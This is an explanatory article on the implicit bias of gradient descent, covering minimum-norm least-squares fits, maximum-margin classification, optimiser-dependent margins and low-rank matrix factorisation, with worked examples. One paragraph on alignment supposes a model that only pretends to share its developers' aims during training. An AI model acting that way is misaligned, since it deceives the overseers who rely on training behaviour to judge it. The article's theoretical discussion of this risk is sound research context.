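# Implicit bias of gradient descent as a theory of what networks learn

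## What implicit bias is and why a training objective does not settle what is learned

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the training objective favours the ones it reaches. Many papers call this implicit regularisation. "Bias" here means a systematic lean, not prejudice. The subject developed around neural networks, which can usually fit their training data in many different ways, and its central question is which of those fits training produces.

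A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Training starts from initial weights, often small random numbers, and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples. The standard method is gradient descent, which at each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. The version usually used in practice, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

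Theorists mostly study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the weights trace a smooth curve. But actual training takes finite steps. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) explains in its literature review that when these steps are small, the average path of stochastic gradient descent stays close to gradient flow on a slightly different loss, with an added penalty on the minibatch gradients.

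A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. A model generalises when its test error is low. It is overparameterised when it has enough weights to fit its training data in many ways. The norm of a set of weights is its length as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the weights (3, 4) have norm 5.

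### The generalisation puzzle

Statisticians long expected a model with too many weights to overfit, meaning that it would fit the accidents of its training set and do badly on new data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, looked for this effect and did not find it. They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing size on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero, but the test error kept falling as the networks grew, even once the weights outnumbered the training examples. In a smaller experiment, it kept falling even after they randomised five per cent of the labels. They used no explicit regularisation, such as an added penalty to keep the model simple. They guessed that the optimisation itself led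 to solutions of low complexity, perhaps of low norm. They also wrote that the vast majority of perfect fits would generalise terribly, though they did not measure that proportion.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the puzzle much harder to dismiss. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings. The labels then had no relation to the images, but the networks still fitted them, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent. The regularisers are random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on the norm of the weights.

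| Network | Training labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | true | on | 100.0 | 89.05 |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | true | off | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | random | off | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | true | off | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | random | off | 100.0 | 10.48 |

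Guessing scores 10 per cent on this test. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 training images, so we would expect it to be able to memorise them. The second row is more surprising, because the network gets 86 per cent of new images right even with no regulariser to stop it from memorising. Regularisers do help, especially on the much larger ImageNet collection, where test accuracy fell from 77.8 to 59.8 per cent without them. But 59.8 per cent across 1,000 classes is still hundreds of times better than chance.

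Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the model class, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the class can fit any labels, the bound is uninformative. Restricting the bound to the part of the class that gradient descent reaches does not solve this. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that gradient descent also fits random labels, which it could not do if that part were small and simple.

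There are also models that fit the true training labels but generalize badly. Zhang and colleagues mention an easy way to construct one in the linear case, by fitting the correct training labels together with random labels for the test images. Since networks readily fit random labels, the same method should work for them. The resulting model would have the same training error as a model that generalizes well, but would do no better than chance on the test images. Something other than training error must therefore explain the difference.

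### One training example, two weights

Even a linear model with two weights shows the effect. The model multiplies the two numbers of its input by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. If the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5, every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly.

If the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², its gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2), which is the current error times the input. So wherever the weights are, a step of gradient descent moves them only along the direction (1, 2).

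If the weights start at (0, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1, the output is 0 and the error is −5. One step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5, and the next moves them to (0.75, 1.5), where the output is 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (1, 2), where the output is 1 + 4 = 5. If the weights start at (4, 0), the output is already 4, so they move less and converge to (4.2, 0.4), where the output is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.

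Both models have a loss of zero, but on the new input (1, 0), the model that started from zero outputs 1 and the model that started from (4, 0) outputs 4.2. Both output 10 on the input (2, 4), because it is a multiple of the training example. The training example determines the weights only along its own direction. Gradient descent leaves the component of the weights perpendicular to that direction at its initial value.

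The pair (1, 2) is the closest point on the line to the origin, with norm 2.24, compared with 4.22 for (4.2, 0.4). This result does not depend on the particular numbers in the example.

### The proof for least squares

Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and at least one weight vector w fits them all, so that w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i. The loss is ½ Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient is Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the current error on it. Each update adds a combination of these inputs to w, so if training starts at w = 0, w stays in their span, the set of vectors formed by scaling and adding them.

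Say that training converges to a perfect fit w\*. Let v be any other perfect fit and write z = v − w\*. Since v and w\* give the same output on every training input, z·xᵢ = 0 for every i, so z is at right angles to all the inputs. But w\* is a combination of those inputs, so z is at right angles to w\* as well. By Pythagoras,

‖v‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖z‖²,

which is larger than ‖w\*‖² because z is not zero. Hence w\* is the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The same argument from any other starting point w₀ shows that training ends at the perfect fit nearest to w₀, which is how (4, 0) led to (4.2, 0.4).

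The proof does not depend on the order of the examples or on using all of them at each step, so it also covers stochastic gradient descent. It does assume that training reaches a perfect fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) stresses this condition, noting that convergence can be checked directly for least squares, but that for networks, whether training reaches a perfect fit and which one it reaches are separate problems.

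The result also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Zhao rewrites each weight as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and runs gradient flow on the u's. Each wᵢ moves at a speed proportional to its size, so weights near zero barely move. In the example, with w₁ and w₂ both starting at 0.0001, the relative growth rate of w₂ is twice that of w₁, so w₂ pulls far ahead and training ends near (0.016, 2.49). As the starting value shrinks, the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5), which is the non-negative fit with the smallest sum of weights rather than the smallest norm. On the input (1, 0), this model outputs roughly 0, while the earlier solutions output 1 and 4.2, even though all three fit the training data.

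Gradient descent selects different solutions in other models. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that for linear classifiers it selects the boundary with the widest margin. They also note that switching to the Adam optimiser changes the bias. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that when a matrix is learned as a product of matrices, gradient descent favours solutions close to low rank.

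### Regularisation, early stopping and inductive bias

Explicit regularisation changes the objective. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss in the example moves the minimum to 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). With λ = 1, the model outputs 4.17 on its own training input instead of 5, trading some fit for smaller weights. Implicit bias only selects among perfect fits, so it involves no such trade. The two can still lead to the same solution. As λ shrinks to zero, the penalised solution approaches (1, 2), which is also where unpenalised gradient descent from zero ends up, and Zhao proves this for least squares in general. With the squared weights, the matching penalty would be different.

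Early stopping means halting training before the loss has reached its minimum. If the run from (0, 0) is halted after two steps, the weights are (0.75, 1.5), the same as the penalised solution for λ = 5/3. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, count this as implicit regularisation, as many authors do. It differs from the effect at issue here because the halted model does not yet fit the training data. Soudry and colleagues make the same distinction and study the bias that remains when training runs to convergence. Early stopping is also too weak to solve the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from it on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet, with the regularisers off, the best accuracy at any point in training was 63.2 per cent, against 59.8 at the end.

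Inductive bias is the broadest of these notions and covers everything that makes a learner generalise one way rather than another, including architecture, initial weights, the order of the data and the optimiser. No learner can do without it. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) retells Tom Mitchell's early argument that a generalisation containing only the training examples predicts nothing beyond them. The table above shows how much architecture contributes. The convolutional and plain networks both fit the true labels perfectly, but the convolutional network scores 86 per cent on new images and the plain one 52 per cent.

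Changing only the optimiser can change what a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another, using stochastic gradient descent, AdamW or Shampoo from the same starting weights. Shampoo, which takes account of how weights interact, produced internal representations with fewer effective dimensions than the other two optimisers did, and the network trained with it forgot less of the earlier tasks.

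### What would make it a theory of what networks learn

A theory of this kind has to use only the training data, the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser to describe the selected solution, without training the network and looking at the result. The description must be precise enough to predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

Given one training example and a start at zero, the least-squares theorem predicts, without any test data, that the trained model will output 1 on the input (1, 0). It does not guarantee that 1 is correct. If the true weights are 4.2 and 0.4, the correct output is 4.2, and the theorem still predicts exactly what the model will output. Predicting that the model will be right requires an assumption about the true rule as well as a theorem about the algorithm.

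Much of the literature fills that gap by arguing that gradient descent finds simple fits and that simple fits generalise. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MNIST using a kernel method, a linear model on transformed inputs, for which they could compute the minimum-norm fit exactly. On raw pixels, the fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6 per cent. Minimising the norm can select one fit within a given representation, but comparing norms is a poor way to predict which representation will generalise better.

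Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model, and this simplicity depends on how the model is written down, as the squared weights do. They find that bounds based on norms and margins also concern classes, and are usually vacuous for models that fit the training data perfectly. Compression bounds can be informative, but only if one assumes that models fitted to real data are compressible.

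For the networks people use in practice, we often have no description of the solution that training selects. Rudoler and colleagues note that rigorous analysis mostly covers shallow or linear models and idealised training, so they measure the bias instead. They look for a penalty whose gradient accounts for the part of training that the loss gradient does not explain. The method recovers known penalties and gives estimates for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. However, it cannot predict the bias before training, because it needs a training run to measure. It would also miss the bias in the two-weight example, where every step follows the loss gradient exactly and the gradient at the end is zero.

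Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They care which of several equally good fits training produces, because good behaviour during training is itself a fit to data. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask whether a system that satisfies the requirements used in training will also satisfy requirements it has not encountered. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to during training could behave identically on every training example. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cites the argument that any estimate of how likely the deceptive case is depends on the inductive biases of training.

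## Maximum margin in classification

The least-squares theorem applies to a model that reaches zero loss and stops. Classifiers usually train on a loss that approaches zero without reaching it, so their weights keep growing. A theory of implicit bias for classification therefore has to predict the direction of that growth.

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, predicts the class from the sign of the score w·x. Multiplying training input xᵢ by its label gives zᵢ, and the classifier gets example i right when w·zᵢ is positive. With u = w·zᵢ, the logistic loss on example i is log(1 + e^(−u)), which is very close to e^(−u) when u is large. If the classifier gets every example right, doubling w lowers the loss without changing any predictions. Training therefore keeps lengthening w, although only the direction of w affects the predictions.

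The margin of w is the smallest w·zᵢ divided by ‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The data are separable if some w has a positive margin. Among the weight vectors that give every example a score of at least 1, the shortest, ŵ, has the largest possible margin, 1/‖ŵ‖. This vector is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, which maximizes the margin explicitly.

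### The theorem and why it holds

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the same direction without being asked to. They assume a linear model, separable data, a smooth loss that decreases to zero with an exponential tail, and a fixed learning rate below a limit that depends on the data. Then, from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. In both cases ŵ log t grows faster, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

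The first step is to show that the weights must grow without limit. Since the data are separable, some vector w₀ has w₀·zᵢ > 0 for every i. The negative gradient of the loss is a sum of the zᵢ with positive coefficients, so its dot product with w₀ is positive, and the gradient is never zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient toward zero, which can only happen if every score goes to infinity.

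With the exponential loss, each step adds a multiple of Σ e^(−w·zᵢ) zᵢ to the weights. If two examples have scores w·zᵢ of 10 and 12, the lower-scoring one has about 7 times (e²) the influence of the other. Once the weights have grown tenfold in the same direction, the scores are 100 and 120, and the ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million. As the weights keep growing, the steps come to depend only on the examples with the smallest score, which are the support vectors.

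Whatever the weights were at the start, or picked up early in training, becomes negligible as they grow. The limiting direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients. Rescale it so that the smallest score is 1, and we have

ŵ = Σ αᵢzᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 wherever ŵ·zᵢ > 1.

These are the KKT conditions of the support vector machine, the first-order conditions that a solution of a constrained problem has to meet. In this problem they are also sufficient, which takes one line to check. Let v be any other vector that scores at least 1 on every example. Then

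v·ŵ = Σ αᵢ(v·zᵢ) ≥ Σ αᵢ = Σ αᵢ(ŵ·zᵢ) = ‖ŵ‖².

Since v·ŵ is at most ‖v‖‖ŵ‖, v cannot be shorter than ŵ.

The logarithm comes from the shrinking steps. If w is about g times ŵ, the support vectors have score g and the gradient is proportional to e^(−g). So g grows at a rate of roughly e^(−g), which gives g ≈ log t. This sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof substitutes ŵ log t into the updates and shows that the total error is small.

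Unlike the least-squares result, this one does not depend on the initial weights, because the weights grow without bound and their finite starting values become negligible. It does depend on the tail of the loss, and Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses with polynomial tails did not lead to the maximum margin. The theorem also leaves out the constant term that most classifiers add to the score. Appending a 1 to every input includes it, but the constant then counts towards the norm, so the resulting boundary is not quite that of the standard support vector machine.

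### Slow convergence and a rising validation loss

The loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one closes only as 1/log t, because the remainder ρ(t) must become small relative to log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand. The natural logarithm of the step count goes from 6.9 to 13.8, so the bound on the margin gap only halves. Halving it again would take a trillion steps. The classifier can therefore keep changing long after the training loss appears to have converged.

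Soudry and colleagues looked for this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the validation set contains examples held out of training.

| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
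| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 10.4% | 0.55 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 11.1% | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.5 |

Between epochs 50 and 4000, the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, while the validation loss more than doubled. Someone watching only the loss would have concluded that the network was overfitting and stopped training early.

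The validation loss can rise while the validation error stays the same, because the loss depends on the length of the weights and the error does not. Suppose the classifier gets one validation example right with a score of 2 and another wrong with a score of −2. Their logistic losses are 0.13 and 2.13. If the weights double in length, the losses become 0.02 and 4.02. The classifier makes the same mistake, but its total loss has nearly doubled. If the maximum-margin classifier gets any validation example wrong, the validation loss grows at least as fast as log t. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

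The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not prove it for deep networks. The theorem extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as when a single layer is trained and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. The table is also weaker evidence for margin growth than it first appears, because much of the improvement after epoch 50 came while the network was still learning to fit its training examples. It got 4 per cent of them wrong at epoch 50. From epoch 400 on, when the fit was almost perfect, the validation error fell by only 0.2 points.

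### Deep networks

The result also holds for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no non-linearity between them. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that with the logistic loss the product of the matrices converges to the maximum-margin direction.

For non-linear networks, most of the theory assumes homogeneity, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added inside a layer). L is then the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. The margin becomes the smallest score divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights.

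*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) analyzes training from the point where the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. It replaces the margin with a smoothed version, log(1/loss) divided by ‖θ‖^L, which approaches the true margin as the weights grow. The smoothed margin never falls under gradient flow. The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it. The smoothed margin rises whenever θ turns. Since it cannot rise without limit, the turning must become small relative to the growth in length. In the limit the gradient lines up with the weights, which gives the KKT conditions for maximizing the margin.

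Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. The margin rose slowly to about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate, and reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The margin also grew in networks with bias terms, which their proof does not cover.

Their theorem left open whether the weights converge in direction. On some smooth homogeneous functions, gradient flow spirals forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the direction does converge for homogeneous networks built from the usual kinds of layer, so the margin on each training example converges too.

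A more serious weakness is that a KKT point need not have the largest margin. The KKT conditions are sufficient for a linear classifier, as shown above, but that proof does not apply when the scores are not linear in the weights. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU units and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class. Suppose that at the start one unit is active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the other is active on neither. The inactive unit never changes because it gets no gradient. The active unit must therefore produce the scores for both inputs, and it ends up pointing along (0, 1), where each input has a component of only ¼. To give both inputs a score of 1, it needs weights with a squared norm of 8. If each unit were active on a different input, a squared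 norm of about 3.9 would be enough, and the margin would be about twice as large.

The trained network is not even a local optimum, because small changes that bring in the idle unit would improve the margin. Standard random initialisation produces this starting condition with positive probability. Choosing inputs that point in more nearly opposite directions can make the shortfall arbitrarily large. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues also prove that a KKT point is a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example, though it may not be a global one.

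Many modern networks are not homogeneous because they have bias terms and, often, residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to near-homogeneous networks, whose departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than their output as the weights grow. The paper proves that the margin rises almost steadily and that the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also smooth enough in its weights, which excludes plain ReLU units, the limit is a KKT point.

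The theorem requires a stronger starting condition. The loss must already be very small, below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from homogeneous and generally gets stricter as the weights grow. The limit solves the margin problem for an idealised network that keeps only the fastest-growing part of the original network's output. In a residual layer that computes x + σ(Wx), where σ is a ReLU-like function, the σ(Wx) part grows with the weights and x does not, so the residual connection drops out of the limiting problem. The theorem therefore covers networks with residual connections, but it describes a stage of training at which those connections hardly matter. It does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it does not apply to standard transformers.

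### The margin depends on the optimiser

All these results concern gradient descent. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. When gradients change slowly, each weight moves by about the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient.

Four training points from a larger synthetic dataset are enough to show the consequence. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction on the full dataset even after two million epochs. The positive points are (0.5, 30) and (1.5, 10), and the negative points are their reflections through the origin, (−0.5, −30) and (−1.5, −10).

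Gradient descent converges to the direction (1.5, 10). With those weights, the point (1.5, 10) scores 102.25 and the point (0.5, 30) scores 300.75. The first point and its mirror image are therefore the only support vectors, and the weights are a multiple of the first point, as the KKT conditions require.

Every example pushes both weights up, and Adam raises them at about the same speed, so the direction of w tends to (1, 1). This direction also maximises a margin, but with the size of w measured by its largest coordinate instead of its length. If neither coordinate may exceed 1, the weights (1, 1) give the two positive points scores of 30.5 and 11.5, and any other choice gives the second point a lower score.

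Both classifiers get all four training points right. On the new input (5, −1), gradient descent's direction gives 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and Adam's gives 5 − 1 = 4, so they assign it opposite labels. The disagreement comes from the units of the second coordinate. If we divide that coordinate by 20 in every training point, both optimisers tend to the direction (1, 1).

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear classifiers, assuming that Adam uses the whole training set at each step and that the learning rate shrinks slowly to zero. They also left out Adam's stability constant, typically 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. If the constant is included and training runs forever, the gradients become small relative to it, and Adam ends up at the same margin as gradient descent. Real runs seldom last that long, so the result without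 the constant probably describes practice better.

Adam's bias also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam when it sees one example at a time. Adam then divides each weight's update by the typical size of the individual gradients, which can differ greatly from the size of their average. On datasets constructed so that all the coordinates of any one example have the same absolute value, this division rescales every weight's update equally, and Adam converges to the ordinary maximum margin. On other datasets, the limit can differ from both margins. Stochastic gradient descent keeps the same bias at any batch size.

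*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the analysis to deep networks. Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It takes the averaged gradient matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to one. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its separate directions. Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam tends to a KKT point for the largest-coordinate margin, and Muon to one for a margin that measures the weights by the largest singular value in any layer. They assume a learning rate that decays fast enough, no stability constant in Adam, and a smooth network, which rules out ordinary ReLU units. They also assume that the weights converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient descent.

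In experiments with small networks that learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, the margins were largely as predicted. Gradient descent reached the largest ordinary margin, and Muon reached the largest singular-value margin. Adam did well on the largest-coordinate margin, but Signum, a simpler method that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, did better. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover.

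Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) show in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* that the better margin to maximise can depend on the data. They compared gradient descent with an idealised Muon on matrix-shaped inputs. Each input contained a pattern shared by its class and a "shortcut" peculiar to that example, which helps a model memorise its label but is useless on new inputs. In one simulation they flipped each training label with 45 per cent probability, and both optimisers fitted all the labels after a single step. When the shortcuts shared a common direction, the idealised Muon classified new inputs almost perfectly, while gradient descent stayed close to chance. When the shortcuts pointed in many different directions, gradient descent did much better.

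No one could have predicted this from the singular-value margin alone, because several classifiers can tie for the largest margin. Braun and colleagues therefore had to analyse the training path to find out which one the optimiser selects. They also proved that the idealised Muon can generalise well after one step and then get substantially worse as training continues towards the maximum margin.

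## Low rank in matrix factorisation, and whether gradient descent is needed for it

In the results so far, the optimiser selects the solution with the smallest norm or the largest margin, and the norm depends on the optimiser. No norm describes what gradient descent selects in matrix factorisation, which is a neural network without non-linear activations. Low rank is a better description, although researchers at first expected a norm to work here too.

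The usual test problem is matrix completion. Suppose each row of a table stands for a person, each column for a film, and each entry for a rating, with most of the ratings hidden. The known ratings are the training data and the hidden ones are the test data. The training loss depends only on the known ratings, so it is the same whatever values are filled in for the hidden ones.

Filling in the table is only possible if the matrix has some structure, and the usual assumption is low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but 975 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 5.

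If gradient descent adjusts the entries of the matrix directly, the hidden entries never change, because the loss does not depend on them. The alternative is to write the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁ and train the two factors. If both factors are full-sized, their product can still be any matrix. But each number in a factor affects a whole row or column of the product, so fitting the known entries also changes the hidden ones.

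### The nuclear norm conjecture

Gunasekar and colleagues tried this on symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2. They ran gradient descent on 300 measurements of each matrix, each one a random weighted sum of its entries. Such a matrix has 1,275 free entries, so many different matrices fit the 300 measurements. Starting near zero and taking small steps, gradient descent still recovered the original matrix well. Its solutions also had close to the smallest possible nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm stayed low even with 25 measurements, which are too few to recover the matrix.

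They conjectured that as the step size and the starting values shrink to zero, gradient descent on full-sized factors converges to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. This would have explained the good recovery, since minimising the nuclear norm is a standard way to recover low-rank matrices and is proven to work under certain conditions.

They proved the conjecture for a special case. The weights in each measurement form a matrix Aᵢ, and the proof requires these matrices to commute, meaning AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. Symmetric matrices that commute share the same eigenvectors, so the problem reduces to tracking separate numbers that each grow at their own rate.

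When the Aᵢ are diagonal, these numbers are the diagonal entries of the learned matrix, and they behave like the squared weights in the first section. When training starts from tiny values, it approaches the non-negative fit whose entries have the smallest sum. For a non-negative diagonal matrix, that sum is the nuclear norm.

In matrix completion, the measurements usually do not commute. Two known off-diagonal entries in the same row are enough to break this condition. The evidence for the general conjecture was therefore experimental, including a systematic search over 3 × 3 matrices with four known entries, where nearly all solutions came close to the minimum nuclear norm.

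The results on real data were less clear. Gunasekar's team used the MovieLens collection of about 100,000 ratings, which 943 people gave to 1,682 films, and held out ten ratings per person for testing.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

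Training the factors gave a nuclear norm about 6 per cent above the minimum, but the test error was lower. This run only roughly approximated gradient flow, so the gap is weak evidence against the conjecture. Gunasekar and colleagues also saw gaps in their simulations, and thought numerical error or starting too far from zero might explain them. They allowed that the conjecture might need weakening.

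### How depth favours large singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, argued that the gap was real. They studied products of N matrices, where N is the depth, and worked out how fast each singular value of the product changes under gradient flow. If σ is a singular value and g is the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases, then σ grows at the speed

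N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g.

The exponent is easiest to derive with ordinary numbers. Let σ be the product of N equal factors a, so that a = σ^(1/N). Changing one factor changes the product by a^(N−1) times as much, since that is the product of the other factors. Gradient flow therefore moves each factor at speed a^(N−1) · g, which moves the product at speed a^(2N−2) · g. Summing over the N factors gives N · a^(2N−2) · g, which is the formula above. For matrices, the theorem also assumes that neighbouring factors start balanced in size, which is approximately true when training starts near zero.

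A singular value of 1 and one of 0.01 with the same g move at the same speed at depth 1, where there is no factorisation. At depth 2 the larger one moves 100 times as fast, and at depth 3 about 464 times as fast. A singular value that gets ahead early therefore accounts for most of the fit, and the loss can reach zero before the others have grown much. In an example with a single measurement, Arora and colleagues showed that from depth 3 onwards a slower singular value levels off, however large the fastest one becomes.

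They tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When few entries were known, gradient descent filled in the hidden ones much more accurately at depths 3 and 4 than at depth 2. With more known entries, it did well at all depths.

They also compared the solutions with the one that has the smallest nuclear norm, using the effective rank, a measure of rank that gives little weight to tiny singular values. It is calculated by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, taking the entropy of the resulting proportions, and raising e to that power. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while singular values of 1 and 0.01 give about 1.06.

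With many known entries, the smallest-nuclear-norm solution was the true matrix, and gradient descent found it at every depth. With few known entries, gradient descent found a solution with lower effective rank but higher nuclear norm than the minimum, and the difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2. So the experiments that had supported the conjecture may have used enough measurements that the low-rank solution also had the smallest nuclear norm.

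The existing theory could not account for this effect of depth. Arora and colleagues showed that the proof for commuting measurements gives the solution with the smallest nuclear norm at every depth. The maximum-margin result for linear classifiers does not depend on depth either. Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm would describe the bias in matrix factorisation, and that one would have to follow the path of training instead.

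### An example that rules out every norm

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed this with a 2 × 2 matrix. The off-diagonal entries are known to be 1, the lower-right entry is known to be 0, and the upper-left entry, x, is hidden.

For any x, the singular values of the completed matrix multiply to 1 and add up to √(x² + 4). The nuclear norm is therefore smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2. As x grows, one singular value grows with it and the other shrinks towards zero. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is about 1.06. So increasing x from 0 lowers the effective rank but raises the nuclear norm.

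Gradient flow on a factorisation of depth 2 or more never changes the sign of the determinant, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the off-diagonal ones. If the determinant starts out positive, x times the lower-right entry must always exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries. Training pushes that product towards 1 and the lower-right entry towards 0. When the lower-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries are close to 1, x must be above about 100. If the loss goes to zero, x goes to infinity.

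Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity too, while the effective rank falls towards one. Starting closer to zero does not change this, because rescaling the initial matrix does not change the sign of its determinant. With common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half of the time, and the theorem covers only those cases.

The theorem about norms assumes that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for depth 2 when training starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix, and saw the same in experiments at other depths. The example also works with slightly different entries. If the lower-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, the same argument shows that x is at least 100 in the limit, while minimising the nuclear norm would still give a value near 0.

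A preference for low rank does not always lead to sensible predictions. If the hidden entry were a film rating, 0 would probably be a better guess than a number that keeps growing as long as training continues.

### Learning one direction at a time

The original conjecture assumed that training settles on a finite solution, which it does not do in the 2 × 2 example with a zero. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, found a counterexample that meets this assumption, a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix in which every known entry is 1 or 100. The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2, a nuclear norm of 400 and no entry above 100. Gradient flow from tiny initial values instead converges to a fit of rank 1 with a nuclear norm of 20,002, which puts 10,000 in an unknown entry where the smallest-norm fit has 100.

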